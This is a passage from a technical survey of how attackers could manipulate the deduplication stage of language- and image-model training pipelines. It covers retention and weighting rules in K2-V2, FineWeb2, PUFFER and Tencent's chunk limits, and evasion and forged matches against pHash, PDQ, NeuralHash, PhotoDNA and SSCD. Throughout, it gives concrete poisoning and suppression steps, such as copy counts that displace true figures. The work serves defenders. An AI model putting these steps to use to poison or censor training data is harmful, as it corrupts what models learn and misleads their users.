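The K2-V2 team's curated sources include court opinions and patents, but also Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Hacker News, where members of the public write the content. Curated documents have therefore not necessarily been fact-checked, and an altered text that an attacker gets into one of these sources receives the same priority as any other document there. The attacker would still have to make the whole document match the original. A long quotation in a busy discussion thread, for example, would share too little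 with the original article.

A pipeline that prefers curated sources can also keep older information. The K2-V2 team's Wikipedia text dates from the last quarter of 2023, while its web pages run to July 2024. If editors corrected an article in early 2024 and another website copied the corrected version, the pipeline would keep the uncorrected one.

### A stored history of earlier documents

All these rules choose among documents that the program processes together. PUFFER, the system from Yang and colleagues, also checks new documents against earlier releases, in four steps:

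1. The program computes one 64-bit key for each band of each new document. Yang and colleagues used 16 bands in their main tests.
2. Within the new release, it groups documents that share a key and keeps the one that comes first by file name and row number.
3. It looks up the remaining documents' keys in the stored history and removes any document that has a key already there.
4. It adds the new keys to the history, ready for the next release.

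This is a first-seen rule that persists across releases. An altered copy cannot displace an article already in the history. But if the altered copy, or a page forged to match the article, enters first, the program will reject the original in every later release in which the two share a key. A false match in FineWeb, by contrast, affects only a single snapshot.

The attacker has to act before the target enters the history, which limits the attack mainly to new pages and to sites that the builder has not yet collected. Predictable text is also vulnerable, such as an annual report that reuses most of last year's wording.

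In step 4, the program stores the keys of documents that passed step 2, even if step 3 rejected them. Suppose a crafted page shares one key with an old document, A, and another with a future document, B. The program rejects the crafted page because of A, but stores its other 15 keys. When B arrives, it matches one of those keys and the program rejects it too. Searching the finished dataset would not reveal the text that displaced B, because the crafted page was never in it. Stored keys can therefore link unrelated documents across releases, even though PUFFER forms no clusters.

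Yang and colleagues keep these keys so that the history can still screen new documents if a builder later withdraws the dataset that contained A. Withdrawal is fast, taking between 2 milliseconds and about 6 minutes in a test on an index with ten billion keys per band. But it applies to a whole dataset, so a builder who finds one bad page has to withdraw everything that arrived with it. Withdrawal also doesn't bring back documents that the program has already rejected. To recover those, the builder must have kept the affected releases and must process them again.

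### Repeating documents that have many copies

K2-V2 and FineWeb2 also repeat some of the surviving documents according to cluster size. The K2-V2 team argues that the number of years a document persists online is a simple but effective sign of quality. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) gives evidence that repeating good text can work. In its experiments, models trained for up to ten passes over a heavily filtered dataset did better than models trained once on the ten times larger collection it came from. This result required adjusting weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small.

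K2-V2's developers chose fixed weights for web documents by judgement and small experiments. The next table applies these weights to an article that nobody else has copied. It assumes that all the altered copies are newer than the original, so one of them survives.

| Altered copies published | Cluster size | Appearances of the surviving copy | Appearances per published page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
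| 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 101 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 | 0.01 |

A single altered copy makes the false version appear three times and removes the true version, which would otherwise appear once. An attacker who can publish 1,000 pages would do best to alter 1,000 different articles once each, for 3,000 appearances in total. Several copies of one article would have to differ slightly from one another, because the pipeline removes exact duplicates before it counts near-duplicates.

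K2-V2's synthetic data could also repeat the false version. The developers selected about 22% of their web documents as high quality and had a language model write questions and answers about each one. They appended these to the document's text to make a second training example. When they tested a sample, they asked another model whether the passage supported each answer, so a wrong figure copied from the passage would pass.

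These weights affect a large part of the training data. According to the K2-V2 team's breakdown, web documents that had at least one duplicate and the question-and-answer examples made from them together make up about 49% of the pretraining mix.

K2-V2 keeps the curated version of a document and gives it a weight of 2 if it appears more than once. An attacker who copies a curated document hoping to replace it therefore gains nothing, and could double its weight.

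### Weights based on filter results

Penedo and colleagues criticised fixed weights like these for giving the most repetition to the most heavily copied documents. Their weights for FineWeb2 follow the quality filters' removal rates instead. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, and any size with a removal rate above the overall rate gets 1. Sizes in between get intermediate weights. If the interpolation is a straight line, the formula for those sizes is:

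weight = 1 + 9 × (overall rate − rate for this size) / (overall rate − lowest rate)

The table shows how this works with invented removal rates and an overall rate of 50%. The invented rates follow the pattern Penedo and colleagues found in most of the languages they checked, where the filters removed unique documents and the most heavily copied ones at higher rates.

| Cluster size | Removed by filters | Weight |
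|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1 |
| 2 | 44% | 4 |
| 5 | 36% | 8 |
| 8 | 32% | 10 |
| 50 | 42% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 1 |

With these rates, an attacker who publishes a page and seven near-copies raises the page's weight from 1 to 10. The attacker may not need the copies. FineWeb2 deduplicates all the snapshots of a language together, so a single page left unchanged also forms a cluster of eight once it has been captured eight times.

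The rule also allows an attacker to reduce the weight of someone else's document. Suppose a legitimate article has eight copies and a weight of 10. If an attacker publishes another 992 copies, the cluster reaches 1,000 and the weight falls to 1. The attacker does not have to change the text or get their own copy kept, and the surviving copy may well be the original. This attack would not work on K2-V2, because its weights never fall as a cluster grows.

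Removal rates may be easier to manipulate in small languages because they depend on few documents. Of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, only 474 have more than 1,000 documents. If a language had no cluster of exactly 37 documents, an attacker could create one from clean text that passes every filter. That cluster size would then have a removal rate of zero and a weight of 10. A builder can avoid this by grouping neighbouring cluster sizes and requiring a minimum number of documents in each group.

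Developers have a strong reason to use these weights despite the risks, because Penedo and colleagues found that repeating documents in this way generally improved their models, even in languages where deduplication alone had little effect. *Fine PT-PT Web* uses a simpler method that raises the weight with cluster size and caps it for very large clusters. It stores the weights as optional metadata, so each developer can decide whether to apply them. Hugging Face also publishes cluster sizes and duplicate counts with FinePDFs, its collection of text from PDF files. Builders can use these figures to spot unusual clusters, but an attacker can also use them to check whether planted copies were counted.

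### Setting a limit for each repeated sentence

Tencent researchers apply a similar idea to parts of documents in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their program splits documents into chunks, usually at the ends of sentences or lines, and counts how often each chunk occurs in the whole dataset. It then calculates how many copies to keep. For a chunk of L characters that occurs C times, their final setting gives:

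1. A starting number, g = C × 0.97^(C − 1).
2. A length factor, a = 1 − L/512, or zero if the chunk has 512 characters or more.
3. The number of copies to keep, 1 + (g − 1) × a, rounded up to a whole number.

| Occurrences | Copies kept, 128 characters | Copies kept, 256 characters | Copies kept, 512 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 33 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
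| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program keeps the copies with the lowest document IDs. It may keep more than the table shows, because it deletes surplus chunks only where they form a continuous stretch of at least 100 characters.

The number of copies kept peaks when a sentence occurs about 33 times and then falls, so here too an attacker can suppress a sentence by posting more copies of it. If a 128-character sentence appears on 33 pages, the program keeps ten copies. If someone then posts it on another 167 pages, the program keeps only one.

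Replacing a sentence is harder, because a chunk normally has to match exactly. Numbers are an exception. Before comparing chunks of ordinary text, the program replaces dates, prices and statistics with placeholders to detect templates, so two sentences that differ only in a figure count as copies. One altered copy would achieve little, since the program keeps both copies of any chunk under 512 characters. With 169 altered copies and one original, however, it keeps only one. If document IDs are unrelated to age or source, the true figure has a 1 in 170 chance of surviving. The attacker would have to place the sentence on 169 otherwise different pages so that document-level deduplication did not remove them first.

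As with FineWeb2, the method has measurable benefits. Models trained on data from the full pipeline averaged 52.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.1 when the program kept exactly one copy of every repeated chunk.

### Recency, provenance or popularity

Each rule for choosing which copy to keep risks a different mistake, and a curator has to decide which matters most. Preferring recent copies keeps facts up to date but lets a stranger replace the original page in the dataset by republishing it. Preferring trusted sources prevents much of that, but it can preserve outdated text and does little for the many web pages that no curated source contains. Favoring widely copied documents can improve a model, but copies are easy to produce, so popularity can be faked.

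One compromise is to treat corrections and republished copies differently. Among captures from the same website, the program could keep the newest, which lets publishers correct their own pages. Among different websites, it could keep the version from the site where the text first appeared, unless a more trusted source has it. An attacker would then need to control the original site or get a copy crawled before the original. The rule would still make mistakes when a publisher moves to a new domain or someone buys an expired one. The builder would also have to keep every document's address and crawl date until deduplication ends.

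To measure popularity, a curator could count the independent websites that carry a text instead of the pages. An attacker would then have to pay for many domains or get the text onto sites that other people run. Captures of the same page in different snapshots would no longer add weight, so the curator would lose the signal of persistence that the K2-V2 team values. A curator who cares more about resisting manipulation than about a small gain on benchmarks can give every surviving document the same weight.

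## Testing perceptual image hashes

Evasion and crafted false matches threaten the deduplication of images as well as text. Researchers have tested image hashes far more thoroughly than MinHash because online platforms use them to find known child abuse images. Interest grew in 2021, when Apple proposed running its NeuralHash on customers' devices. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, note that Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism but left NeuralHash on the devices. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from research on systems that scan for known images, and only some of it applies to training data.

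### From an image to a string of bits

pHash turns an image into 64 bits by measuring its coarse patterns of light and dark. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, describe the steps:

1. The program converts the image to greyscale, blurs it and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. It rewrites the 1,024 brightness values as a sum of 1,024 wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine checks. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number that gives its strength. This step is the discrete cosine transform, C = MXMᵀ, where X is the small image, each row of M is a cosine wave and C contains the coefficients.
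3. It keeps an 8 by 8 block of coefficients for coarse patterns and discards the other 960.
4. It finds the median of the 64 coefficients and writes a 1 for each one above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

Suppose the program kept only four coefficients: 12, −3, 5 and −8. Their median is 1, so the hash is 1010. Compressing the image might change them to 11, −2, 5 and −9, which gives the same hash. If an edit raised the second coefficient from −3 to 6, the median would rise to 5.5 and the hash would become 1100. Changing this one coefficient flips two bits because half of the bits are always 1.

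PDQ, a hash that Meta released in 2019, works in much the same way. It shrinks the image to 64 by 64 pixels and keeps a 16 by 16 block, which gives 256 bits.

NeuralHash uses a neural network to choose the features. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and describe how it works:

1. The program resizes the colour image to 360 by 360 pixels.
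2. The network turns the image into a list of 128 numbers. Apple trained it to give similar lists for an image and an altered version of it, and different lists for different images.
3. The program multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, which gives 96 weighted sums.
4. It writes a 1 for each positive sum and a 0 for each negative one.

Each weighted sum corresponds to a plane that cuts the space of possible lists in two, and the bit records which side the image is on. Two images have the same hash if they are on the same side of all 96 planes.

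With either kind of hash, two images match if the number of differing bits is within a threshold. Jain and colleagues tested PDQ with thresholds of 70, 85 and 90 bits out of 256. If the hashes of unrelated images were random, apart from having equal numbers of 1s and 0s, the chance of two differing in 90 bits or fewer would be between one and two in a million. In a collection of a billion images, each image would falsely match more than 1,000 others. With a threshold of 70, fewer than one image in a thousand would have any false match. The hashes of real images resemble one another more than random hashes do, so a builder would need a stricter threshold than this calculation suggests.

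### What the attacker optimises

In both attacks, the attacker searches for a small change δ to their image x. Let h be the hash function and d the number of bits in which two hashes differ.

- **Evasion:** find the smallest δ for which d(h(x + δ), h(x)) is above the threshold.
- **Crafted false match:** find the smallest δ for which d(h(x + δ), h(y)) is at or below the threshold, where y is the target image.

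Most tiny changes to an image leave every bit of its hash unchanged, which makes the bits hard to work with directly. The attacker instead uses the numbers behind the bits, which change smoothly. In pHash these are the distances of the coefficients from the median, and in NeuralHash they are the weighted sums. The attacker adds a penalty for visible change and computes the gradient of the total, which shows how the total would respond if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker then adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that helps and repeats until the real bits meet the goal.

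pHash gives an attacker even more help because its main step is linear. Jain and colleagues worked out the exact cost of evading a version that compares the 64 coefficients directly, without rounding them to bits. To move the hash by a distance T, the attacker must change the shrunken image by at least T. A change of exactly T is enough if all of it goes into the 64 patterns that the program keeps. The reverse also holds. Changes confined to the other 960 patterns have no effect on the hash, so two small images can differ in all of those and still match.

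An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the hash function's code or network, can calculate gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the resulting hashes. They then have to estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different images, which can take thousands or millions of queries.

### Crafting an image that matches a chosen one

With white-box access, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer could give almost any image the same hash as almost any other. They tested three simple hashes (aHash, dHash and pHash) and six based on neural networks. For each hash, they took 1,000 pairs of images from different categories and 1,000 pairs from the same category, then tried to alter one image in each pair so that its hash was identical to the other's. The success rate for the 256-bit versions was between 94% and 100%, including 97.3% for pHash.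 Random images almost never had the same 256-bit hash, so accidental matches did not inflate these figures.

The altered images did not always look natural. Their average structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals, where 1 means identical, was 0.76 for aHash and between 0.61 and 0.66 for the neural hashes. The researchers had kept the penalty for visible change low to get as many matches as possible.

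Struppek and colleagues produced cleaner images when they attacked NeuralHash. They hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs to stand in for a database of banned images, then altered 10,000 other photographs so that each one's hash would match a dog hash. They succeeded with 90.81% of them, and the altered images had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals. But each photograph only had to match the dog hash already closest to its own, which is easier than matching the hash of one chosen image.

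That choice makes the result less relevant to an attacker who wants a particular image removed from a dataset, because that attacker's target is fixed. But the attacker can start from any image. Someone with 20,000 photographs could hash them all and alter the one whose hash is closest to the target's, which would give them about as much freedom as Struppek and colleagues had.

An attacker may not need to know the whole hash. The three simple hashes all begin by shrinking the image, and Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that if two images are identical after this step, they will match whichever of the three hashes is used. Attacks carried over well between neural hashes built on the same kind of network, but rarely between simple and neural hashes, so the researchers suggest using one of each.

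Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, came close to forging matches without access to the network. They blended pairs of unrelated images in varying proportions and found that the hash changed almost in proportion to the blend. An attacker can therefore roughly predict the NeuralHash of a mixture from the hashes of its parts. A well-designed perceptual hash should prevent this by giving a half-and-half blend a hash that looks unrelated to those of both originals.

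They used this to search for mixtures of 250 images that came close to each of 150 target hashes. They never got an exact match, but the average similarity was about six standard deviations above chance. For 96 independent random bits, that would mean about 78 match and 18 differ. A pipeline that requires identical hashes would not match such a pair, but one that allows 20 different bits could.

### Matches that nobody crafted

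NeuralHash also matches some unrelated images by accident. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports two pairs of different images in ImageNet, a standard research collection, that have identical hashes. ImageNet's main training set has about 1.28 million images, or about 8 × 10^11 pairs. If the 96 bits were random, the expected number of identical pairs would be about 10^-17, so two such pairs show that the bits are far from random.

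Two pairs would be a negligible loss for a dataset of that size, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. At the same rate, a billion images would produce about 1.2 million accidental pairs. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two cases, and a threshold that allowed hashes to differ by a few bits would add more pairs.

Accidental matches are much more common among images of one kind. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed only human faces and found several pairs of different images with identical NeuralHashes after about 65,000 evaluations (2^16), although a 96-bit hash like NeuralHash should in theory need about 2^48. Sixty-five thousand images make about 2 billion pairs, so the rate of matches per pair was hundreds of times higher than in ImageNet. For PhotoDNA, Microsoft's 1,152-bit hash, they found near-matches between different images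 after about 25,000 to 131,000 evaluations, depending on the threshold. NeuralHash also often failed to match images it should have matched.

These results mean that dataset builders who check only the overall error rate can miss heavy losses in one category. A collection of portraits, product photographs or medical scans could lose many more legitimate images than a varied collection of the same size.

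### Altering an image so that it no longer matches

Evading a match is easier than forging one, because the attacker can move the hash in any direction away from its original value. Jain and colleagues tested evasion with black-box access to five hashes: aHash, dHash, PDQ, pHash and the version of pHash without rounding. They put 100,000 ImageNet images in a database, tried to alter 1,000 of them so that they no longer matched their own entries, and repeated the experiment ten times. The attack succeeded on every image in every run, except for one image in one aHash run.

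Those figures include all successful attacks, however much they changed the image. Jain and colleagues also measured the average change per pixel, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white, and considered changes of up to 0.10 imperceptible. Within that limit, and at the loosest threshold tested for each hash, the attack still succeeded for 95.3% of images with dHash, 86.8% with aHash, 83.5% with pHash and 73.4% with PDQ.

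Loosening the threshold further would make the attack harder but would also match more unrelated images. Jain and colleagues estimate that the thresholds needed would probably flag more than a billion images a day on a messaging service. In a dataset, such false matches would remove legitimate images.

With white-box access to NeuralHash, Struppek and colleagues changed at least one bit of the hash for all 10,000 images they tried. A version of the attack that altered as few pixels as possible worked for 98.2% of images and changed an average of 21.5 pixels. A one-bit change evades only systems that require identical hashes. However, the researchers also succeeded with every image when they required half of the bits to change, which is more than any usable matching threshold would allow. The altered images still had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals.

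Bhatia and Meng changed an image's NeuralHash by blending in a small amount of another image. This needed only black-box access and worked for all 10,000 pairs they tested, with an average similarity of 0.981. They counted any changed bit as success, so the 100% success rate is little evidence that the attack would evade a pipeline that tolerates some differing bits.

Ordinary editing changes the hash too. Struppek and colleagues applied standard edits to the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Moderate compression changed only about 2% of NeuralHash's bits, but several other common edits changed more than 20%. A deduplication program that uses NeuralHash would therefore miss many copies edited for ordinary reasons, as well as those disguised deliberately.

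### Why one study found the same hashes robust

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They attacked PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash with black-box access and reported that all three were notably robust. They argued that earlier researchers had ignored the limits a real attacker faces, and set three of their own:

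- The average change per pixel had to stay below 0.10.
- The attacker could query the hash at most 5,000 times per image.
- To count as evasion, the attack had to change at least 30% of the bits, because most pairs of unrelated images differ by more than that.

The tests used 100 images and several search methods. The table shows the best method's success rate for each hash, including results for lower requirements.

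| Share of bits that must change | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| 30% | 92% | 28% | 1% |

Much of NeuralHash's apparent robustness comes from the 30% requirement. A detector that allows only 10% of bits to differ would have missed 99% of the altered images. Evasion attacks on PhotoDNA succeeded 92% of the time even by the strictest standard in the table.

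A builder with a very large collection could not safely use a threshold as loose as 30%. Even if most unrelated pairs differ by more than that, a tiny fraction of exceptions among a billion images would cause mass deletion. Madden and colleagues note that many NeuralHash values for different images are only about 30% apart.

However, the threshold does not explain the results for PDQ. Even Jain and colleagues' loosest setting required more than 90 of 256 bits (35%) to change, compared with 30% for Madden and colleagues. The next table compares the two studies.

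| Study | PDQ bits that must change | Limit on average change per pixel | Maximum queries per image | Images that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | more than 35% | none | about 8 million | 100% |
| Jain and colleagues | more than 35% | 0.10 | about 8 million | 73% |
| Madden and colleagues | at least 30% | 0.10 | 5,000 | 1% |

Image quality explains the drop from 100% to 73%. The further drop to 1% occurred with the same limit on visible change and an easier requirement for the bits, so the most likely cause is the number of queries. Jain and colleagues allowed up to 1,600 times as many queries, although most of their attacks finished well before the maximum. The two teams' different search methods may also account for some of the gap.

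According to Madden and colleagues, so many queries are needed because small changes to an image flip hash bits almost at random, and this noise obscures the gradient the attacker is trying to estimate. Averaging over more queries reduces the noise. An attacker who can calculate the gradient from the network avoids the problem.

The same factors probably explain the disagreement about crafted false matches. Madden and colleagues tried to bring each image within 10% of a target hash and failed every time. They contrast this with a 2023 study by Prokos and colleagues, who used 30 images and counted a distance of up to 30% as a match. By Madden and colleagues' account, that attack succeeded for 83% of images with PhotoDNA, using about 2 million queries and changing the images by 0.19 per pixel. With PDQ, it succeeded for 100%, using about 600,000 queries and changing the images by 0.42 per pixel,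 so the PDQ forgeries must have looked heavily altered. When Madden and colleagues applied the 30% standard to their own attacks, they still never succeeded. The looser standard alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and the extra queries and visible change probably do.

In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran white-box and black-box attacks on eight neural hashes, including NeuralHash, using the same images and the same limits on visible change. White-box attacks evaded detection 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.6% for black-box attacks limited to 1,500 queries. Madden and colleagues' findings are therefore evidence about attackers who can query a hidden hash only a few thousand times, and don't show that the hashes are safe against someone who has the code.

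### Training a hash to resist attack

One defence is to include attacks when training a neural hash. Singhi, Gupta and Struppek did this with *DINOHash* (2025), an open-source hash for tracing AI-generated images. In Sun and colleagues' tests, white-box attacks still evaded it every time.

A hash trained against known attacks may still fail against a better one. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a hash for which a program can prove that no attack up to a certain size will work. The program calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network. Suppose that an input lies between −1 and 2, and that a tiny network multiplies it by 2, then by 3, then by 4, replacing negative values with zero after each of the first two steps. The range becomes 0 to 4, then 0 to 12, then 0 to 48. No change that keeps the input between −1 and 2 can move the output outside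 the range 0 to 48.

CertPHash applies this to every pixel at once. During training, one penalty keeps the whole range of hashes for an altered image close to the original's hash, and another keeps the ranges for different images apart. When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 (about 3% of the full scale), the researchers could prove that evasion was impossible for 100% of test images and that false matches were impossible for 95%. With ordinary training against attacks, they could prove this for 0.01% and 0% of images, respectively.

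The guarantee against false matches covers only pairs of images in the test set, because nobody can check every possible image, and only changes within the 3% limit. But someone trying to displace an image from a dataset can use a picture that looks obviously altered or was never a photograph. CertPHash also worked on images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller, so the proofs do not cover full-size pictures.

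Published results also conflict on whether CertPHash is usable. In their own tests of 16 kinds of ordinary editing, Yang, Liu and colleagues found that CertPHash distinguished edited copies from different images better than three other hashes did. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.92 for PDQ, 0.93 for PhotoDNA and 0.84 for NeuralHash. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of CertPHash, one modelled on PDQ and one on PhotoDNA, and counted a pair of images as a match if no more than 20% of the bits differed. The PDQ version matched every pair of unrelated images, and the PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of them.

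Both sets of results could be correct. An AUC measures only whether true copies tend to be closer together than unrelated images, so it can be high even if every pair falls below the chosen threshold and so counts as a match. Sun and colleagues may also have used a setup that did not suit the hash. Either way, a builder would have to measure false matches at the threshold the pipeline uses, because a hash that matches every pair is impossible to evade but would reduce the dataset to a single image.

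### Adding protection to an existing hash

Sun and colleagues' own defence, DualShield, works with an existing hash and has two parts. The first, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to both images and compares their hashes, repeats this many times, and takes the majority result. An attacker then has to alter the image enough to change most of the comparisons. The second, hardening, slightly changes an image before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are harder to disguise.

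The researchers tested DualShield on 300 images per hash with three limits on the attacker's changes, equivalent to about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 per pixel value. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over the eight hashes and three limits.

| Protection | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% |

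The averages include the two CertPHash versions, which are hard to evade partly because they match too many images. For the other six hashes, white-box attacks succeeded about 58% of the time against smoothing alone and 16% against both parts of the defence. Results also varied widely by hash. At the highest limit on image changes, attacks still defeated the full defence 60% of the time for NeuralHash and 98.3% for SimDINO, although changes that large were clearly visible.

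Smoothing also guarantees mathematically that no change smaller than a radius R can reverse the vote. The radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the proportion of noisy comparisons that are matches, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Because the program estimates p from a sample, it uses a cautious lower value. The average radius with both parts of DualShield was about 0.3 for all eight hashes.

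This is very little protection. The radius measures the total change to a picture's 786,432 colour values, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly, a total of 0.3 is less than a tenth of one brightness step (out of 255) per value. An attacker who changed 6,000 values, fewer than 1% of them, by a single step each would be outside the guarantee. The attacks in the experiment were 130 to 600 times larger than the radius.

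All eight hashes scored nearly the same because the test's settings capped the score. Sun and colleagues used noise of strength 0.1 and 5,000 comparisons. Even if all 5,000 are matches, the lower estimate of p is only 0.9986, which gives a radius of 0.2993. Seven hashes scored exactly that and NeuralHash scored 0.2987, so the test cannot show which hash is most robust. The PDQ version of CertPHash also got the maximum score, even though it matched every pair of unrelated images.

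The defence makes some hashes worse at finding innocent copies. For SSCD, a neural network built to detect copied images, the share of lightly edited copies missed rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation. For NeuralHash, it rose from zero to 7.7%. Hardening can also leave visible marks. The average similarity between hardened images and their originals was 0.70 for DINOHash and 0.99 for the PDQ version of CertPHash.

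Most of DualShield's benefit would be unavailable in deduplication. Hardening protects images whose owners prepare them before publication, but an attacker who wants many copies of a poisoned image in a dataset makes every copy and would not harden any. That leaves smoothing, which needs many runs of the neural network for each pair. A builder with a billion images could apply it only to pairs that a faster search had already found, and that search might miss a successfully disguised copy.

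DualShield was also not designed to stop crafted false matches. Sun and colleagues checked only whether it increased accidental ones, using 2,000 unrelated image pairs per hash. Finding none in that sample is reassuring for a small database, but it doesn't rule out a rate of one in a million. At that rate, each image in a collection of a billion would have about 1,000 false matches.

Madden and colleagues propose a simpler defence, flipping some of the hash bits at random. When they flipped 10%, the success rate of their best attack on PhotoDNA fell from 92% to 27% at the 30% requirement. The flips make the attacker's queries less informative, so the defence doesn't help if the attacker can run the original hash. It would also harm deduplication, because if the program flipped a random 10% of the bits in each stored hash, the hashes of two identical images would differ in about 18% of their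 bits.

### What changes when the task is deduplication

An attacker who wants to manipulate a dataset often has better access to the hash function and the target image than one who wants to fool a scanner. Microsoft makes PhotoDNA users sign non-disclosure agreements, and Apple planned to put only an encrypted list of banned hashes on its devices. Dataset builders often use open-source hashes such as pHash, which anyone can run as many times as they like, and the image the attacker wants to displace is usually on the public web. When the builder uses a published hash, white-box results are therefore the right guide, and Madden and colleagues' limit of 5,000 queries does not apply.

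Image quality also matters less when attacking deduplication than when attacking a scanner. Someone who evades a scanner wants people to see the image afterwards, and a forged match works best if the recipient notices nothing odd. Nobody looks at most images in a large training set, so a crafted image only has to pass the automatic filters and match the target. An attacker could therefore accept the visible noise in some of Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's examples. A poisoned image has to meet a higher standard because the model must still learn from it. None of these studies trained a model on the altered images.

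A false match also has different consequences in deduplication than in scanning. In the scanning systems that researchers have studied, a match leads to a report or a further check, and Apple's design required several matches before anyone could decrypt the images. A deduplication program deletes an image after a single match, usually without human review, and the image's owner has no way of noticing. A builder can add a second automatic check before deletion.

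Other differences make the attacker's task harder. A forged match removes the target only if the retention rule keeps the forgery instead, whereas a scanner flags any image that matches its list. A pipeline that resizes or compresses images before hashing them may also undo a match that was barely close enough. Struppek and colleagues note that an attacker can guard against this by pushing each of the 96 sums further past zero, though that would probably make the change to the image more visible.

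The largest gap in the evidence is about evasion by many copies at once. A person evading a scanner needs one altered image that no longer matches the original. A poisoner who wants 250 copies in a dataset also has to keep them from matching each other. This could be harder than for text, because the easiest bits to change are those whose underlying values are close to the threshold, and separate attacks on the same image may all flip those bits. If two copies each changed a random 20% of the bits, they would differ from each other in 32% on average, but if both changed the same 20%, their hashes would be identical.

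Jain and colleagues also considered whether a scanner's operator could stop the attack by adding altered images to the database as they turned up. They started each attack from a different random point and allowed somewhat larger changes, which made the hashes more varied but slightly reduced image quality. They concluded that adding known variants to the database would not stop the attack. A poisoner could use the same approach and discard any copies that still matched. But the researchers did not run their altered images through a deduplication program, so it is unknown how many copies would survive.

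## Testing duplicate detection based on embeddings

NeuralHash computes an embedding of an image and then reduces it to 96 bits. Other detectors compare the embeddings directly, usually by cosine similarity. They recognise more heavily edited copies than perceptual hashes do, and they can match two text documents that share no phrases. But cosine similarity changes smoothly with the input, which helps attackers, as it does with perceptual hashes.

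### How SSCD learns to recognise copies

Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, describe SSCD, a neural network for finding altered copies of images. Training works as follows:

1. The program makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it, or by adding text or an emoji.
2. The network turns every version into a list of numbers.
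3. The program adjusts the network so that versions of the same image get similar lists and versions of different images get dissimilar ones.
4. A further adjustment pushes each image's list away from its nearest neighbour among the other images.

The fourth step makes similarities more comparable across different kinds of image, which a builder needs in order to use one threshold for all of them.

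Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same source picture, so two photographs of the same building are not copies. They designed SSCD to produce a shortlist of possible copies, which a second program then checks in more detail. A dataset builder who deletes images based on SSCD's score alone skips that check.

### The MONET pipeline

Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, describe a collection of 103.8 million captioned images for training image generators. They started with 2.9 billion images, including 2.1 billion from the English part of LAION, a large open collection of web images. Most of LAION never reached deduplication because filters for size and visual appeal first cut it and another web collection, COYO, to a combined total of about 91 million images.

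The team then removed duplicates in three steps:

1. They removed images with the same web address and used pHash to find near-exact copies. This removed about 19.7 million images within the separate sources and later 1.94 million across sources.
2. They computed an SSCD embedding of 512 numbers for each remaining image and found its 64 nearest neighbours.
3. They linked every pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 and kept one image per cluster, chosen by resolution and aesthetic score. This removed another 5.22 million.

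SSCD's developers recommend the 0.75 threshold because about 90% of the matches it produced on a standard test set were correct. Aubin and colleagues also inspected samples of their own pairs on both sides of the threshold.

pHash recognises recompressed and resized copies but misses flips, large crops and colour shifts, which SSCD catches. pHash also confuses unrelated images that have the same layout. The team found pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background, whose hashes were only one bit apart. SSCD can't correct such a mistake if the pipeline has already deleted the image.

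SSCD's false matches come mainly from images that share a template, because it largely ignores text inside images. Two bar charts with the same design but entirely different data had a similarity of 0.92, and two quote cards with the same portrait but different words had a similarity of 0.91. pHash separated the charts, whose hashes differed in 20 of 64 bits, but the quote cards' hashes differed in only 4.

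An attacker could exploit this without any optimisation. To displace a quote card, they could publish the same portrait with different words at a higher resolution. SSCD would probably match the two, and the retention rule favours the larger image.

MONET drops an image if either detector finds a match, so a poisoned copy has to evade both, but an attacker can get a legitimate image removed by fooling only one. If the pipeline required both detectors to find a match, it would keep both bar charts, but also most flipped and heavily cropped copies.

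MONET also applied its blocklist after removing duplicates, a weakness it shares with WanJuan-CC. At that stage, the team deleted images with visible watermarks and images whose web address contained the name of a stock-photo company. An attacker could therefore get a photograph removed from the dataset by posting an enlarged copy at an address containing one of those names. MONET drew on existing collections, which limits this attack, but a builder who filtered a fresh crawl in the same order would be exposed.

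### Grouping embeddings with SemDeDup and D4

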